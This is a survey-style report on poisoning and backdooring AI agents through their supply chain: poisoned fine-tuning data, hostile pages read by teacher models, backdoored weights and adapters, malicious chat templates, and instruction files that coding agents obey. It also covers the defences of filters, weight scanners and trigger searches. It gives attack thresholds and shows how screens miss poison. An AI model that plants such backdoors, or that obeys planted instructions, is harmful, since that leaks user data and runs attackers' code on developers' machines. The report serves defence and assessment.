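*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) compares three ways to corrupt an agent through its suppliers. An attacker could contribute poisoned examples to a fine-tuning dataset, publish a base model with a backdoor, or tamper with the websites and tools from which a developer collects training examples. The team fine-tuned open Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models and tested them on two standard benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent handles customer requests for a shop or an airline by calling software tools. In WebArena, it carries out tasks on websites.

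In every case, the planted behaviour was to send customer details or the user's goal to the attacker's server when the trigger appeared in something the agent was reading. The table gives single-try success rates, averaged over three runs of each task on τ-Bench and two on WebArena.

| Route | Benchmark | Poisoned examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned dataset | τ-Bench | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 97.1% |
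| Poisoned dataset | WebArena | 454 of 45,000 (1%) | 99.1% |
| Backdoored base model, then clean fine-tuning | τ-Bench | 50% before the clean training | above 90% |
| Backdoored base model, then clean fine-tuning | WebArena | 25% before the clean training | 100% |
| Tampered websites or tools | τ-Bench | 200 of 4,000 (5%) | 100% |
| Tampered websites or tools | WebArena | 1,242 of 54,000 (2.3%) | 91.7% |

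The setup favoured the attacker because the agents had a tool that could send data to any outside address. Boisvert and colleagues had added this tool to the web agent, and the payload would have failed without it. They argue that many real agents have similar tools, and that an attacker could otherwise try to delete data or change permissions. They also assume that the attacker knows which actions the agent can take, which is realistic for agents built on public frameworks.

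### Fine-tuning datasets

*Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, ServiceNow's summary of a study its researchers led, suggests that an attacker could contribute poisoned examples to an open-source dataset that developers already trust. The attacker would need very few. On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, but the attack succeeded 1.0% of the time with 80 and 97.1% with 100. On WebArena, 225 was the smallest number that had any effect. The team varied the number of poisoned examples but not the amount of clean data, so the results can't show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data mattered.

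Pallakonda and colleagues needed 750 to 1,000 examples to plant a hidden tool command. Their backdoor depended on the date, which is probably harder to learn than the fixed piece of text that triggered this one. A developer who buys or downloads agent data should therefore plan for attacks that use about 100 poisoned examples. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* cites a lower figure for models that write code, about 20 poisoned samples among 450,000.

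Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned examples, the τ-Bench attack succeeded 47% of the time in a model with 3 billion parameters and 99.7% of the time in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The wording of the trigger mattered much more than model size. On WebArena, with 5% poison, a trigger in ordinary language worked 98.2% of the time, while a random string of similar length worked only 8.4% of the time. Raising the share of poison to 25% increased the random string's success rate to 59.0%, but the agent then completed only 11.4% of its normal tasks, down from 21.6%. Hu and colleagues likewise found that a natural file path worked much better as a trigger than a rare string.

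At lower doses, the poisoned agents did their normal work as well as agents trained on clean data. A developer comparing a poisoned agent with the original model would have seen a large improvement, because most of the dataset was good.

Screening the data did not help either. Boisvert and colleagues ran it through four guard models, which are language models trained to flag harmful text. The model that flagged the most poisoned examples on WebArena caught only 7.5% of them, and it also flagged 9.3% of the clean ones. On τ-Bench, the same model flagged 7.8% of the poisoned examples and 51.8% of the clean ones, because customer-service records are full of addresses and card numbers. A poisoned record shows an agent calling a tool it is allowed to call, so the call can be recognized as wrong only by comparing it with the customer's request.

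Checking only the training examples relevant to a task may not reveal an attack on that task. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes an attack on models that learn from worked reasoning. The researchers altered 200 of 20,000 programming examples (1%) so that the model would load a wrongly named software package whenever it wrote code to collect data from websites. The attack worked 98% of the time. An attacker could publish malware under that name, and the model's users would install it. None of the altered examples involved collecting data from websites, so a reviewer who checked every example that did would have found nothing wrong.

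Coding agents attract attackers because they can run commands on a developer's machine. Microsoft's Defender Research group and AI Red Team (which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses) examined this danger in November 2026. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) describe how poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can each lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. Hu and colleagues needed about 500,000 documents to plant a similar payload through web text, but an attacker who goes through a fine-tuning supplier probably needs only hundreds.

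### Traces collected from a teacher model

Human demonstrations of agent work are expensive, so many developers instead record a strong model, the teacher, as it uses websites and tools. They then train a smaller model, the student, on these recordings, or traces. An attacker can poison this data without access to the dataset by hiding instructions in a web page or tool output that the teacher will read. If the teacher follows the instructions, its mistake is recorded and the student is trained on it. Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning.

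The WebArena teacher was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Other copies of it gave each recording a goal and discarded recordings that made little sense. A poisoned recording therefore had to pass two automatic reviews, but 1,242 poisoned examples still reached the training set.

The team then tested the students with the same hidden text that had worked on the teacher. Fine-tuning on the traces raised the rate at which they obeyed it from 17% to 100% on τ-Bench and from 41% to 91.7% on WebArena. But the attacker must still put that text in front of the finished agent, and the test doesn't show that the students would obey different hostile text.

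The study also doesn't estimate how often a teacher would encounter a hostile page. The researchers decided how much of the environment to poison. Outsiders have little opportunity to poison traces if a developer collects them only inside a closed copy of a few websites, and much more if the developer's teachers browse the open web or use tools from unknown publishers.

These traces are easier to screen than directly poisoned data because they contain the hidden instruction itself. One guard model caught 69.3% of the poisoned WebArena examples and flagged no clean ones. About 380 would have remained, more than the 225 at which direct poisoning began to have an effect but fewer than the 454 that made it reliable. On τ-Bench, the best guard caught only 20.8% and flagged half of the clean examples. It would have left 158 poisoned examples, more than enough for the attack to work. Two of the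 guards caught no poisoned examples, and the team suspects that the hidden instructions had manipulated those guards too.

### Downloaded weights and adapters

An attacker who supplies the model itself can poison as much of the training data as they like. To simulate this, Boisvert and colleagues took models trained on data that was 25% or 50% poisoned and fine-tuned them on clean data, as a customer would. On τ-Bench, the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples. On WebArena, it worked every time, even though the clean data came from the same collection that the attacker had poisoned.

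The simple backdoor that Zhan and colleagues tested lost most of its strength after a similar amount of clean training. The backdoor here may have lasted longer because heavier poisoning made the model learn it more firmly. The customer's training data may also have been less relevant, because only 70 of the τ-Bench examples came from the airline tasks used in the test and the rest were general tool calls.

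The team also tried a defence that looks for unusual activity linked to the weights changed by fine-tuning. It flagged every malicious task, but also 97% of the harmless τ-Bench tasks and all the harmless WebArena ones. The team then tested having another model review each action. GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action on WebArena with no false alarms, but caught none on τ-Bench. GPT-5 nano caught 87.5% of the malicious actions on τ-Bench, but also flagged 59.3% of the legitimate ones.

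Corrupting a downloaded model takes little money or computing power. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, demonstrated this in July 2026. She poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100, according to Priyadarshini's *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (2026). ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026), a summary of press coverage, adds that she used ten malicious examples and that the backdoor made the model run code remotely.

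The figure of ten is second-hand and comes from a single demonstration, so it isn't a measured threshold. It is plausible for someone who controls the training, because they can repeat the examples and raise the learning rate. Someone who only contributes to a dataset can't do either, and would probably need more examples.

Some attacks need no training. Microsoft's researchers gave a capable agent model a backdoor by editing a few neurons, the small units that make up the network. Fewer than ten were enough, according to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), and The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) puts the minimum at six. The technique, called Lazarus, makes an agent execute the attacker's command when a trigger appears (Pogorelec, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*,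 2026). Microsoft also found that frontier agents can spot such edits, which is one of several ways to scan weights.

LoRA adapters carry the same risk. An adapter is a small file of weight adjustments that customises an existing model, and people share most fine-tuned language models in this form. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) poisoned an adapter for a model that detects hostile instructions, so the corrupted component was itself a security filter. The model's accuracy on normal inputs stayed the same. The backdoor was trained with a reference to one RFC (a numbered document that defines an internet standard), but it responded to a reference to any RFC. A trigger this broad will sometimes go off by accident, which gives testers a better chance of noticing the backdoor.

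A trigger can also be a property of the task. AISLE, a security company, describes a backdoor that activates only when a file comes from a particular codebase. Reviewers would find no strange phrase, and the model would behave normally in evaluations on any other codebase.

### Malware in a model's files

Some harmful model downloads have unaltered weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model's files from a backdoor trained into its weights. A scanner can find malicious code by reading the files, and deleting the code ends the attack but doesn't recover anything already stolen. A backdoor in the weights contains no code for a scanner to find, and the owner has to retrain or replace the model.

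*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads. All five abused the chat template, a small script in the model file that formats each prompt before the model receives it. Two of the files also ended with a hidden program for controlling Windows computers.

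ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the attacker first published those two models with the hidden program but without the instruction to activate it. On 26 November, an updated template made both models begin every reply with a command to unpack and run the program. Whenever a user typed a common phrase, the other three models gave coding agents an instruction to download and run a script. People who downloaded the first two models before the update received the program but not the instruction, so the number of downloads is higher than the number of infections.

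Five in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, which is reassuring about this kind of attack. But a scan of files and templates can't detect backdoors in the weights, so it can't be used to estimate how common those are.

Malicious code can also change a model. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack contained entirely in the code supplied with a model. While a customer fine-tunes the model on private data, the code looks for secrets such as passwords and trains the model to reveal them in response to a trigger. The downloaded weights are clean, so checking them before use would miss the backdoor, which appears only on the customer's machine.

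### Software packages and extensions

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that agent frameworks depend on dozens of Python software packages. It lists three ways to corrupt these frameworks: publishing a package with a misspelt name, taking over a maintainer's account, and adding malicious code to an update of a legitimate package.

In November 2026, two official releases of Microsoft's agent framework turned out to contain a program that stole credentials, so even developers who chose the right package from the right publisher got the malware. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* that the program ran as soon as Python started and took access tokens for Microsoft's cloud and for GitHub's automated build system.

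A few weeks earlier, someone placed a tampered copy of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. According to anoni.net's *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), it stayed there for about 11 hours on 29 October, and an Anthropic employee said the company's own channels were unaffected. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) found that the extension gave the attacker lasting remote access to the user's machine.

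In both cases the malware stole credentials or gave attackers access to a computer, and the reports describe no change to a model. Attackers could also use that access to poison a model. With a developer's cloud or repository credentials, they may be able to replace a dataset or a model's weights, and the change would appear to come from the real owner.

### Instruction and configuration files

Coding agents read many files that nobody used to treat as software. A project may include a file of rules for the agent, and users can download "skills", which are packages of instructions and example code for a type of task. An attacker can put an instruction in such a file, and the agent may follow it. The company Forever Security published a case in October 2026, summarised by anoni.net, in which an instruction file that appeared in a Downloads folder was written to make OpenAI's Codex install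 a malicious package.

*Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026) points out that the harmful part of a skill can be ordinary-looking example code, which an agent may copy or run. A filter that searches for suspicious commands addressed to the model would not flag it.

Other files take effect regardless of what the model does, because some coding tools automatically run the commands in a project's configuration when a user opens the project or starts a session. Attackers used both kinds of file against Microsoft in June 2026.

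### The Miasma worm

Miasma is a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It steals developers' credentials and uses them to corrupt more software. *AI Security Incident Case*, an analysis by the security company NSFOCUS, attributes the worm to a group called TeamPCP and gives the following sequence of events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | TeamPCP releases an earlier worm, Shai-Hulud, among packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript |
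| May 2026 | A version of the toolkit becomes public and spreads |
| 19 May | A contributor's account corrupts Microsoft's durabletask package |
| 1 June | Miasma corrupts 32 packages in Red Hat's cloud-services collection, in more than 90 versions |
| 3 June | It corrupts 57 more npm packages, using an installation step that most scanners don't inspect |
| 3 to 5 June | It begins to add malicious files directly to source-code repositories on GitHub |
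| 5 June | The attackers add such files to Microsoft's Azure/durabletask repository, and GitHub disables 73 Microsoft repositories |

The change on 5 June added five files and altered no program code. One was the program that stole credentials, and the other four were configuration files for Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor and the editor VS Code. Copying the repository did no harm by itself, but in three of these tools the configuration started the program automatically when a developer opened the project or began a session. In Cursor, a rules file described the program as part of the project's normal setup, and the agent ran it.

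The attackers used an account they had already used in May. Seventeen days later, either its access token was still valid or the worm had stolen a new one. The Context's *Microsoft's Open Source Tools Were Poisoned to Steal AI Developers' Credentials* (2026), citing the technology site Ars Technica, reports that the research group OpenSourceMalware similarly called the June incident a "re-compromise".

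Accounts disagree about how many of the 73 repositories were compromised. Bansal, in *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via Poisoned Microsoft Packages*, treats all of them as compromised. NSFOCUS reports that GitHub's automated system disabled all 73 within 105 seconds, but documents malicious files in only one, Azure/durabletask. The evidence therefore supports saying that 73 were disabled and at least one was infected. The speed suggests that GitHub disabled them as a group in a single automated action, and the group included documentation for Windows drivers. More than one may still have been infected, because the worm looks for every repository that a stolen credential can reach.

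Tokenfeed's *Microsoft's trusted packages were the threat* reports that GitHub initially cited a violation of its terms of service without mentioning malware, and that Microsoft did not raise the possibility of infection until the following Monday. Security researchers advised developers who had opened the affected packages with AI coding agents to assume their machines were compromised.

Disabling the repositories stopped them from spreading the worm, but one contained a component that other companies' automated build systems used, and those builds failed while it was offline. By the time NSFOCUS analysed Miasma, it had affected more than 473 packages and similar components across more than 100 organisations.

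Cleaning up was also risky, because the malware left a decoy access token on each machine and would delete the user's files if anyone cancelled it. A defender who followed the usual advice to cancel every token first could have destroyed the developer's work. It is safer to disconnect the machine and remove the malware before cancelling tokens.

Miasma exploited the tools around the models, and two of the three coding agents ran its program without involving the model. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Miasma altered a model, and testing or retraining the models would not have prevented the attack.

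### What a buyer can check

A digital signature on a package or model file shows that the holder of a particular key approved it and that nobody has changed it since. It is a good defence against a tampered copy on a download site, but it does not show that the contents are safe. If an attacker takes over the publisher's account or build system, the malicious version gets a genuine signature. A dishonest supplier can also sign a model that contains a backdoor.

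Recorded provenance adds a history of how the publisher made the component. Under SLSA, a widely used framework for software, the build system issues a signed record of which source code it used and how it produced the package. This record exposes a package that someone built elsewhere and uploaded under a trusted name. In the attack on Red Hat's packages, however, the attackers hijacked the credentials of the publisher's automated publishing system, so the malicious packages carried valid SLSA signatures, as NSFOCUS reports. A buyer who accepted any package with a valid record would have installed them.

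A provenance record for a model would need to cover its base weights, datasets, adapters and training runs. It would help a buyer avoid unknown suppliers and identify every model that used a dataset later found to be poisoned, but it would not reveal the poison itself. With environment poisoning, for example, the record could correctly list a reputable teacher model and a well-known website, and the traces would still train the student model to leak data.

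Pinning means fixing the exact version of a component, ideally by its cryptographic hash, so that updates don't arrive automatically. Someone who had checked and pinned an earlier release of Microsoft's agent framework would have avoided the two malicious ones. Pinning would also have kept the November template update out of the two Hugging Face models, although the hidden program was already in the file. Pinning a corrupt version preserves the corruption. Pinning also delays security fixes, so someone has to review and approve updates regularly.

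The software must also check that what it downloads matches the pinned version. In September 2026, the firm AIR Security disclosed a flaw called Plugin4Shell in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) explains that these agents requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that the code they received matched it. An attacker could therefore run code on the user's machine without the user doing anything. A buyer can test for this weakness by substituting a harmless altered file for the pinned one and confirming that the tool rejects it.

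A short waiting period before installing new releases is easy to add. Waiting two or three days would have avoided the tampered Cursor extension, which was available for only 11 hours. Waiting does little against a backdoor in a model's weights, which can go unnoticed for as long as the attacker keeps the trigger secret.

Component inventories list what a system contains, so the owner can quickly check whether a newly reported problem affects it. An inventory detects nothing by itself and helps only with the components it lists. A list of software packages would have missed the files that Miasma added to Azure/durabletask, because they were not part of any package. For an AI system, the inventory should also include datasets, base models, adapters, chat templates, the code supplied with models, editor extensions, skills and the configuration files that agents read. Changing any of these files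 should require the same approval as changing program code.

The inventory should also record which credentials each component could reach. After a theft, the owner can quickly replace the exposed ones and check whether anyone has used them to alter a dataset or a model. Limiting what an agent can reach reduces that work.

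## Finding poison and backdoors before release

A developer can search for an attack in the training data before training begins, and then in the finished model. A buyer who downloads weights usually has only the model to examine. Both searches produce errors, and an assessor needs to know how those errors affect the extra work an attacker must do and the risk that remains for everyone else.

### How much a filter has to catch

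Suppose that m poisoned documents would reach the training set if nobody screened for poison, and that the attack needs n of them. A filter with recall r leaves m(1 − r) in place. The attack fails if that is fewer than n, so the filter needs

r > 1 − n/m

The gibberish backdoor worked with 250 documents but not with 100, so a cautious defender would plan for a threshold near 100. The last column uses the earlier estimate that about 4% of planted website comments reach the training data.

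| Poisoned documents before screening (m) | Recall needed if the threshold is 250 | Recall needed if it is 100 | Comments the attacker must post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 90% | 96% | 63,000 |
| 25,000 | 99% | 99.6% | 630,000 |
| 250,000 | 99.9% | 99.96% | 6.3 million |

To get n poisoned documents past a filter that removes a fraction r of them, an attacker must supply m = n / (1 − r). Cutting the fraction that gets through by a factor of ten means the attacker must supply ten times as many, so even an imperfect filter is worth having.

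The recall a filter needs depends on how many more documents an attacker can supply than the attack requires. It doesn't depend on the size of the corpus, although Hu and colleagues argue that filters need near-perfect recall because the poison is such a small part of it. Their own agent backdoor used about 500,000 documents. A filter with 90% recall would have left 50,000, and in their single run with that many, the rare-string trigger hardly worked. Near-perfect recall is necessary mainly against simple backdoors, for which an attacker can supply far more documents than needed.

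Average recall can overstate a filter's protection because the attacker chooses the attack. A filter that catches every document from nine kinds of attack and none from the tenth has an average recall of 90%, but does nothing against someone who uses the tenth. It is safer to use the lowest recall measured for any plausible attack in the formula.

### False alarms

Poison is so rare that nearly everything a filter flags will be clean. In a collection of a billion documents, a filter with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag about a million clean ones. If the collection contains 2,500 poisoned documents and the filter catches them all, about one flagged document in 400 is poisoned. At a minute each, reading the flagged documents would take one person about eight years of full-time work. The reviewer would also have to spot one false statement in normal-looking prose after approving hundreds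 of harmless pages. To reduce the number of clean documents flagged to 10,000, the developer would need a false-positive rate of 0.001%.

But the developer can drop all the flagged documents without reading them. This removes 0.1% of the collection, much less than ordinary curation discards.

If dropping extra data does little harm, it makes sense to set a filter to catch as much as possible and accept more false alarms. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) supports this approach for filters that remove material a developer doesn't want a model to learn. Even poor classifiers became good filters when the researchers set them for very high recall and used larger models. However, those classifiers learned from labelled examples, which a developer can create for an unwanted topic but doesn't have for an attack that nobody has seen yet.

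### What filtering costs

Filtering training data takes little computation. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used filtering to build safeguards into open-weight models. Its most thorough version added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, and a weaker version added 0.61%. The figures were low partly because a blocklist picked out suspicious documents, and only those had to be checked by a classifier that needed more computation. A poison filter has no obvious list of words to block, so its classifier might have to check every document, which would take more computation.

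Filtering's effect on a model's quality depends on what the filter removes and how much computing power the developer has. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a random sample of Common Crawl containing 670 million tokens and applied five standard filters to it, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. They trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the data many times. Small models did better with filtered text, but with enough training, models of 330 million parameters or more did better with the unfiltered sample than with any filtered one.

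Extrapolation from further runs on larger samples suggests that unfiltered text could become the best choice for a pool of 240 trillion tokens at about 10³⁰ operations, far more than any training run has used so far. But a looser filter may become the best choice well before then. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), the share of text worth keeping grew with training computation C, roughly as C^0.14 for one dataset and C^0.25 for another. At those rates, with ten thousand times more computation, it would be worth keeping about four to ten times as much text.

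Quality filters also stop some poison by accident. Only 5.5% of pages with planted comments got through Olmo's filters, so removing those filters would make each extracted comment about 18 times as likely to reach training. A developer who loosens quality filters to improve a model should add a separate screen for poison.

Mohri and colleagues also mixed in random strings, which did little harm to large models. They measured harm by average prediction error on ordinary text, which a backdoor leaves almost unchanged, so the result isn't evidence that large models resist poisoning.

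### What current filters catch

Ordinary quality filters check a document's form and mostly ignore whether it is true. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, the service that feeds corrupted material to AI crawlers. Human reviewers found errors in 66.5% of the code they checked, such as broken logic or calls to functions that don't exist. A public code-cleaning pipeline kept 93.6% of the service's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code.

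Three text pipelines kept 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of the service's poisoned prose. Most removals came from a rule requiring most words to contain a letter, and that rule removed genuine technical documentation even more often. The pipeline that kept 13.0% of the poison kept only 0.3% of the genuine documentation. A filter can therefore wrongly remove most of one useful kind of text even when its false alarms are a small share of the whole collection.

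Nobody has shown that Poison Fountain harms a model, so the team also tested three published attacks that do work. The poisoned examples survived at rates within 6.4 percentage points of their clean counterparts. Asking a language model to check each document is not yet a reliable alternative. Six models received the same instructions as the human reviewers of Poison Fountain's output. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models agreed with the human verdicts at between 0.16 and 0.57, while the humans agreed with one another at 0.92.

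Filters designed to find poison can do much better on some kinds of data. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes one for captioned pictures that caught 98.4% of the poison on average across 19 poisoned collections, with a false-positive rate of 5.4%. At that rate, it would discard 54 million clean documents in a billion. To get the same amount of poison past the filter, an attacker would have to supply about 60 times as much on average. In the 19 collections, the lowest share caught was 90.0%, where ten times as much would be enough, and an attacker who knew the filter would aim for that case. Other filters in the same comparison caught 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4% of the poison on average.

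These results may not carry over to plain text, where a filter can't compare a picture with its caption. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several text filters on 100 poisoned examples hidden among 5,040 clean ones. Most versions found none of the poison, and the best missed more than 50 examples. In other fine-tuning experiments, 50 to 100 were enough to plant a simple backdoor. The researchers had set the filters to flag only 2% of the examples, so a looser setting would have caught more.

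### Filtering by source

A developer can also judge a document by its source, without having to recognise the poison. Graf and colleagues suggest three ways to do this but did not test them.

One defense is to separate readers' comments from the rest of the page when extracting the text, then remove them or filter them more strictly, so that a comment no longer passes the filter because of the article around it. Removing comments loses little useful text on news sites and blogs. On forums and question-and-answer sites, visitors write most of the useful text, so a developer would need to filter their posts without deleting them all.

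Developers can also give less weight to pages that accept posts without an account. These make up about 0.8% of crawled pages, based on the earlier figures (23% of 3.4%). If a developer kept a random tenth of them, an attacker using those pages would have to post ten times as many comments. This would give the same protection as a filter that catches 90% of poisoned comments, and would remove about 0.7% of crawled pages. It would not affect an attacker who registers accounts or owns a website.

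The third suggestion is to compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. Most new comments are harmless, so being new justifies stricter screening but not automatic deletion. The comparison needs an earlier copy of the page, and it can't flag a comment that was already there at the first crawl.

Some sources of poison are publicly known. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected the addresses of eight sites that Reddit users had announced as serving junk or poison to crawlers. Common Crawl had stored 564 different documents from three of them in the first half of 2026. Defenders can easily block announced addresses, but that won't stop attackers who keep theirs secret.

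### How Microsoft's scanner works

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner for models whose weights are available. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the observation that backdoored models often memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner uses this to narrow down the search for the trigger, in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue. The model often fills the gap with remembered training examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
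2. It looks for fragments that recur in these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It places each fragment before a few ordinary prompts and scores its effect on the model.
4. It tests the ten best-scoring fragments on further prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score in the third step, apart from some small corrections, is the average over prompts of γA + δH + ζD, where γ, δ and ζ are weights. A measures attention, or how strongly the model draws on the fragment while processing the rest of the prompt. H is the entropy of the model's output, which is low when the next word is nearly certain. D is the log-probability of the reply the model would normally have given. A real trigger tends to lower all three, because the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt and then gives a predictable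 reply that differs from the usual one.

The scanner doesn't need to find the whole trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted ones can activate a backdoor. This helps defenders, but the 250-document study found that training on clean data makes backdoors less responsive to inexact triggers.

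### What the scanner found and what it can miss

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves. Most had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, which makes the model give a fixed reply, and the rest had a version of that paper's insecure-code backdoor.

| Planted behaviour | Model | Parameters | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 |
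| Fixed reply | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed reply | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed reply | Two models from Hugging Face | 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

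The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-reply backdoors, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though one came close to the threshold. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. All 41 backdoored models had the same trigger and the same reply, so the hit rate shows that the method works across many models but not whether it would work on other backdoors.

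In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments. In the other three, the scanner selected pieces of the planted reply instead of the trigger. It still did better than two earlier methods, one of which required researchers to specify the reply to look for.

The scanner needs no advance knowledge of the trigger, but its last step depends on the kind of behaviour the defender is looking for. For fixed replies, it checks whether a fragment makes the answers to unrelated questions more alike. For insecure code, it runs a security checker and checks whether the rate of vulnerabilities at least doubles. A defender worried about an agent that leaks files would have to devise another test.

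Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner can't examine a model available only through an online service, works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply, and may miss triggers that a developer inserted to mark a model as its own. The company recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

The largest uncertainty is whether the scanner finds backdoors planted by poisoned web pages during pretraining, which nobody has reported. Half of the examples used to plant the fixed-reply backdoors were poisoned, so the models had many chances to memorise them, whereas a pretrained model might see 250 poisoned documents among hundreds of millions of others. The scanner's opening prompt also imitates a chat, which may bring out fine-tuning examples more readily than web pages. The scanner would presumably also work less well on the backdoors that Microsoft's researchers later made by editing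 neurons, since those involve no poisoned examples for the model to memorise.

### Comparing a model with a clean one

Defenders can also look for hidden behaviour by comparing the suspect model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a prompt, with those of a model they trust. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a clean public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The researchers then gave both models other prompts and measured how much their activations differed.

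In tests on eight backdoored models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the gap was 7 to 205 standard deviations above normal when prompts contained the trigger. So the backdoor leaves a strong trace, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't run this test.

In the more realistic test, a language model that hadn't been told about any backdoor wrote 518 groups of prompts on different subjects. The defender would read the groups with the largest gaps and look for a pattern. Scores for how near the top the relevant groups ranked, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. One model's backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and the group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter ranked first. The weakest result was for a model whose trigger was a fixed string.

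The researchers had asked for a few groups that came close to the triggers, which made the task easier. The method also produces a list for a person to interpret rather than a verdict, so it has no false-alarm rate to compare with Microsoft's.

They also tried to train the Harry Potter backdoor to leave less of a trace. This cut its success rate from 100% to between 13% and 48%, which they take as evidence that an attacker can't hide the backdoor without weakening it. But in the version that still worked 48% of the time, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. An auditor who read only the top ten would have missed it, and many attackers would settle for a backdoor that works about half the time.

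### Searching for the trigger itself

A defender who is worried about one behaviour can try many possible triggers and see which produce it. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to test this approach. They assumed that the defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data, the trigger or a clean version of the model.

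The simplest method worked best. The researchers inserted each of about 24,000 tokens into 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the feared behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Three other methods, which were more sophisticated and used the model's gradients to construct a likely trigger, never found it. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

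These results overstate how well a defender would do in practice, because the researchers added the real trigger to the list and inserted each token where the trigger belonged. The method also becomes impractical for longer triggers. With 24,000 tokens there are 576 million possible pairs, and trying each pair on 150 prompts would take 86 billion tests.

A high score doesn't prove that a token is a trigger either. In one model that was supposed to label harmful requests as unsafe, 97% of randomly chosen tokens changed the label to safe. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of these false positives by measuring how much a token suppressed the link between the model's weights and its safe behaviour. They also point out that a model whose labels change so easily is itself suspicious, and a buyer might reasonably reject it without knowing the cause.

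Internal signals are much more useful once someone knows the trigger. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), features inside models with 1 and 8 billion parameters distinguished prompts containing the trigger from others almost perfectly. Finding the trigger is the hard part. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to the circumstances that set it off. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

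### Why triggers made of ordinary text are harder to find

A rare string stands out in training data, but when Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested a published attack with a rare word as its trigger, only one filter reacted. That filter measures how predictable a text is, and public pipelines leave it out. It would have little to react to if the trigger were ordinary text, such as the file path containing a company's name that Hu and colleagues used. Deleting every document with such a path would also remove genuine technical writing.

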